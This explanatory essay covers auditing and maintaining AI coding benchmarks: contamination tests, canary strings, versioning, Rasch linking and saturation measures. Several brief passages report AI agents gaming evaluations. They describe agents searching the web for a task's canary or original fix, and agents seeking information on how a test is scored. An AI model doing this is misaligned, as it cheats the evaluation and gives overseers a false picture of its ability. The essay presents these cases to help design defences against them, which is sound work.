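Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the builders did about leaks, and a separate score on any cleaner part of the set. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published the conclusions of its two audits but not its verdict on each task.

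This complaint is fair. With a list of the broken tasks, anyone could rescore old results on the valid ones and replace the 72% to 100% range calculated above with a single number. OpenAI did release its labels in 2024. The two reviews of Pro disagreed about how many tasks were broken, so they would produce more than one "clean" score, which would also be worth knowing.

Ganhotra also criticises the private benchmarks that companies now report next to public ones. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal set called Expert-SWE without explaining what the set contains or who checked it, so outsiders can't audit the score.

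Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contained errors, well below the 16% that OpenAI later found. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed", though it still publishes results. In March 2026, a METR study found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The benchmark had therefore been both rejecting good solutions and accepting bad ones, so fixing only the overstrict tests would have raised its scores while bad solutions continued to pass.

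### Testing for memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On a set of 500, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, more than the gain of the previous six months.

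To test directly for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to get each model to reproduce it. One model judged how much task-specific detail each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. All three questioned models reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

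This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples without giving the share of tasks affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more gradual method that can show how little prompting a model needs to recall a task. Experts split each report into pieces and reveal them one at a time, from vague to specific, while the model has no access to the code. After every round, they check whether its answer contains details of the task that they haven't yet revealed. The method needs expert time for every task, so it is expensive to repeat for each new model.

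An easier test is to compare an agent's solution with the stored one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of other coding work, did this for attempts that had passed. When agents wrote tests, typically only about 10% of the lines they added matched the reference. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still remember the idea and write it differently. *PatchBench* (2026), which covers security repairs, reports such a case, in which an agent added the same check as the original developer, in the same place and with the same return value, but changed an error message and added a comment. Comparing only the text would understate how similar the two repairs are.

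The best evidence that a model has memorised a reference fix is that it reproduces a detail nobody could work out from the task, such as the wording of a comment. Close resemblance alone isn't proof, because a missing boundary check, for example, may have only one sensible fix.

One can also look for contamination in the scores. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra, found that models did much better on programming problems resembling their training data than on the least similar ones. Part of that gap could be because common problems are easier. LiveCodeBench collects problems by date, which allows a cleaner comparison of scores on problems from before and after a model's training.

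AI companies now check their own models for memorisation. Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of it when releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI added a memorisation warning to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra points out that both companies still reported the scores.

### Version numbers, marker strings and private items

Version numbers are the easiest remedy. On the official SWE-bench leaderboard, minor version numbers mark only changes that should hardly affect results. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave its own setup a new major version after upgrading the test environments, the limits on text and the software around the model. Scores improved significantly, although the tasks were the same. A version number therefore has to cover everything that affects a score, including the grader and the agent's tools.

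The main expense is rerunning old agents under the new version. Epoch AI reran key models and leaves older results out of its default chart. It also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Developers have made similar cuts under the same benchmark name, using 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that its own omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less.

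A **marker string**, often called a canary, is unique random text that builders put into a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and keep them out of training data. It takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if developers filter for it and copies of the tasks include it. Somebody who discusses a task in a blog post will probably leave it out. SWE-bench's solutions were public in the original projects before the benchmark existed, so a marker could not have protected them. An agent can also cheat by searching the web for a task's marker to find the solution, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells its LLM judge to fail any agent that obtained a solution this way.

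Keeping items private is more reliable but much more expensive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private code, which the firm had to license. Eight agent setups made 640 scored attempts in total, and the best setup succeeded 38.8% of the time. With only ten tasks, that figure could be as much as 30 points away from the setup's success rate on similar work, no matter how many times the setup repeats the tasks.

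Agents can also find the answers to unreleased tasks if the solutions are public. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, hasn't released the 132 tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark, but they come from open-source projects whose solutions are online. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it gives a score of zero to any attempt that looked up the original fix. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve avoided this problem in DeepSWE by writing new tasks and never submitting the solutions to the projects.

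METR reported in August 2026 that agents had searched for information about how a test was scored, so a team should also keep its labels and grading scripts where the agent can't reach them.

### Comparable scores or fresh items

To compare this year's agent with last year's, a team needs to test both on the same items. But the longer it keeps those items, the more likely it is that models have been exposed to them, that developers have tuned agents to them, or that the agents' work has changed. Any schedule for replacing items therefore trades off comparability between years against protection from these problems.

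Artificial Analysis has chosen to keep its coding index current, taking it through eight versions between May and November 2026. Of the three original parts, it dropped SWE-Bench Pro after a month, replaced one set of terminal tasks with a harder one, and changed the judge and 127 grading criteria in the third. Most of these changes fixed faults, but scores from May and November are barely comparable.

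Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how far a new version can move scores when the models stay the same.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

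The new tasks separate these models much better, with scores spanning 21.6 points instead of 7.6. But there is no fixed conversion between old and new scores. Opus 5.5 scored about nine points lower on the new version, and the same drop would put SWE-2 at 41%, when it actually scored 23.9%.

**Shared items** offer a more careful way to connect two versions. Educational testers have long used them to put different years' exams on one scale. The simplest method is the Rasch model, in which θ is an agent's ability and z is an item's difficulty:

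P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

An agent with an ability of 1.4 passes an item of difficulty 0 about 80% of the time and an item of difficulty 1 about 60% of the time. If the new items are one unit harder on average, judging by results on the shared items, a fall from 80% to about 60% means the agent is as good as before.

The model can fit coding results well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* applies it to 134 agents on all 500 tasks. In pairs of one pass and one failure, drawn from results not used to fit the model, it gave the pass a higher probability 94% of the time.

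Linking assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every agent, but FrontierCode's uneven drops suggest that this isn't always true. It also relies on shared items, which are the oldest in the new set and so the most likely to have leaked. If new agents pass them from memory, the linking model will overestimate both those agents' ability and the difficulty of the fresh items.

A team with one agent doesn't have enough results for a Rasch model, but it can run the old and new versions of its agent on both sets at the changeover. Suppose the travel company's old agent scores 84% on the old items and 76% on the new ones, and its new agent scores 88% and 83%. The new agent is ahead by four points on the old set and seven on the new one, so the team can tell that the drop from 84% to 83% doesn't mean the agent got worse. This takes two extra runs and no extra labelling, but the old items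 have to keep working until the changeover.

Some repairs hardly disturb comparisons. When the terminal benchmark in the coding index got better grading scripts, Artificial Analysis kept the 66 tasks and applied the new scripts to the saved output of old attempts, so it didn't need to rerun the agents. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) also kept its tasks but repaired outdated software and removed unreliable tests, and the ranking of the models changed little.

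Replacing part of the set on a schedule is a reasonable compromise. If the travel company replaces 50 of its 200 items every quarter, 150 items carry over each time and no item stays in the set for more than a year. Labelling the new items takes about 33 hours of work a quarter if two labellers each spend 20 minutes per item. The company should use only the 150 items that carried over to compare results with the previous quarter's.

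### Looking after the old items

Running the reference solutions through their own graders is a cheap way to check the environment. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for all 113 of DeepSWE's stored solutions in less than an hour and for less than a dollar. Four failed, even when Kim ran each one alone. The cause could be a mistake in the task, an unreliable test or software that had changed since Datacurve built the environment. All 113 had failed on Kim's first run because a component was missing from the test machine, so it is worth checking one's own setup before reporting that a benchmark is broken.

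A team can run this check every night, but the check can't detect a changed rule, because the stored solution and the grader are both based on the old rule. The travel company's reference solutions would still pass after the company introduced the $25 fee.

Only people can find that kind of error, by **relabelling a sample** of old items under the current policy without seeing the old labels. Fifty items at 20 minutes each take about 17 hours. Even if the team finds no wrong labels among the 50, up to about 6% of the whole set could be wrong, so a small sample is better at revealing widespread errors than at ruling out a few bad items. When the company knows that a rule has changed, it should instead use the recorded policy versions to find every item the rule affects.

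The team should also record why a label changed. If the policy changed, the old label was correct when it was made, and earlier scores remain valid. If the labellers have become stricter, which is the criteria drift described earlier, the old and new labels follow different standards, and the team has to choose one standard and apply it to both. If the old label was a mistake, earlier scores need correcting.

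Items that the agent passes every time no longer help anyone improve it, but they are still useful for checking that a change hasn't broken anything. Anthropic suggests moving them to a **regression suite**, a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass and that the team runs after each change. The team should move an item only after several passes, since one pass may be luck.

The team running the suite also needs to decide in advance how many failures should trigger an investigation. If the suite has 100 tasks and a healthy agent passes each of them 99% of the time, it will fail one task per run on average. Four or more failures would happen by chance in only about 2% of runs, so four would be a sensible threshold. For a few tasks, a single failure is serious enough to investigate, such as when the agent deletes the wrong customer's account.

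Someone needs to be responsible for all this work. Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team for the testing software and to have product staff and subject experts contribute most of the tasks.

### When to retire a set

SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as OpenAI's preferred coding benchmark, and SWE-Bench Pro lasted five. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, argue that builders should adopt criteria for retiring or revising a benchmark, and propose a measure of how far it has lost the power to separate the best models. It takes the gap between the top model's score s₁ and the fifth model's score s₅, and divides it by the uncertainty of that gap:

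R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = e^(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they clearly differ. A high value can mean either that the models have mastered the tasks or that their scores are similarly low. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

A study of 60 language model benchmarks found saturation in 29 of them, and more of it in older ones. That share depends heavily on how the formula treats benchmark size. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, it calculates uncertainty as if a set of n items had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 200-item set and the fifth scores 90%. With √200, or about 14 items, saturation is 0.77, which counts as high. With all 200 items it is 0.03, which counts as low. Using the full item counts for the 60 benchmarks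 kept only 18% of them in the same class, although their order changed little. The measure is therefore better for deciding which of several sets to replace first than for deciding whether a particular set needs replacing.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test items private does little to delay saturation. The evidence is thin, since only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, but the conclusion is plausible because models that can't memorise the items can still get better at the tasks.

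The travel company could stop using the set to choose between versions once two releases in a row pass more than 95% of the valid items, or once a relabelled sample shows that more than 5% of the labels are wrong. It would move the items to the regression suite in the first case and send them back to the labellers in the second.

The team should write the rule before it needs it, because changing the benchmark can change the ranking. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. This doesn't discredit OpenAI's audit a few weeks later, since the engineers' findings concern the tasks and OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. But a company that can drop a test whenever it likes will be tempted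 to look hardest for flaws in the tests on which it does badly.
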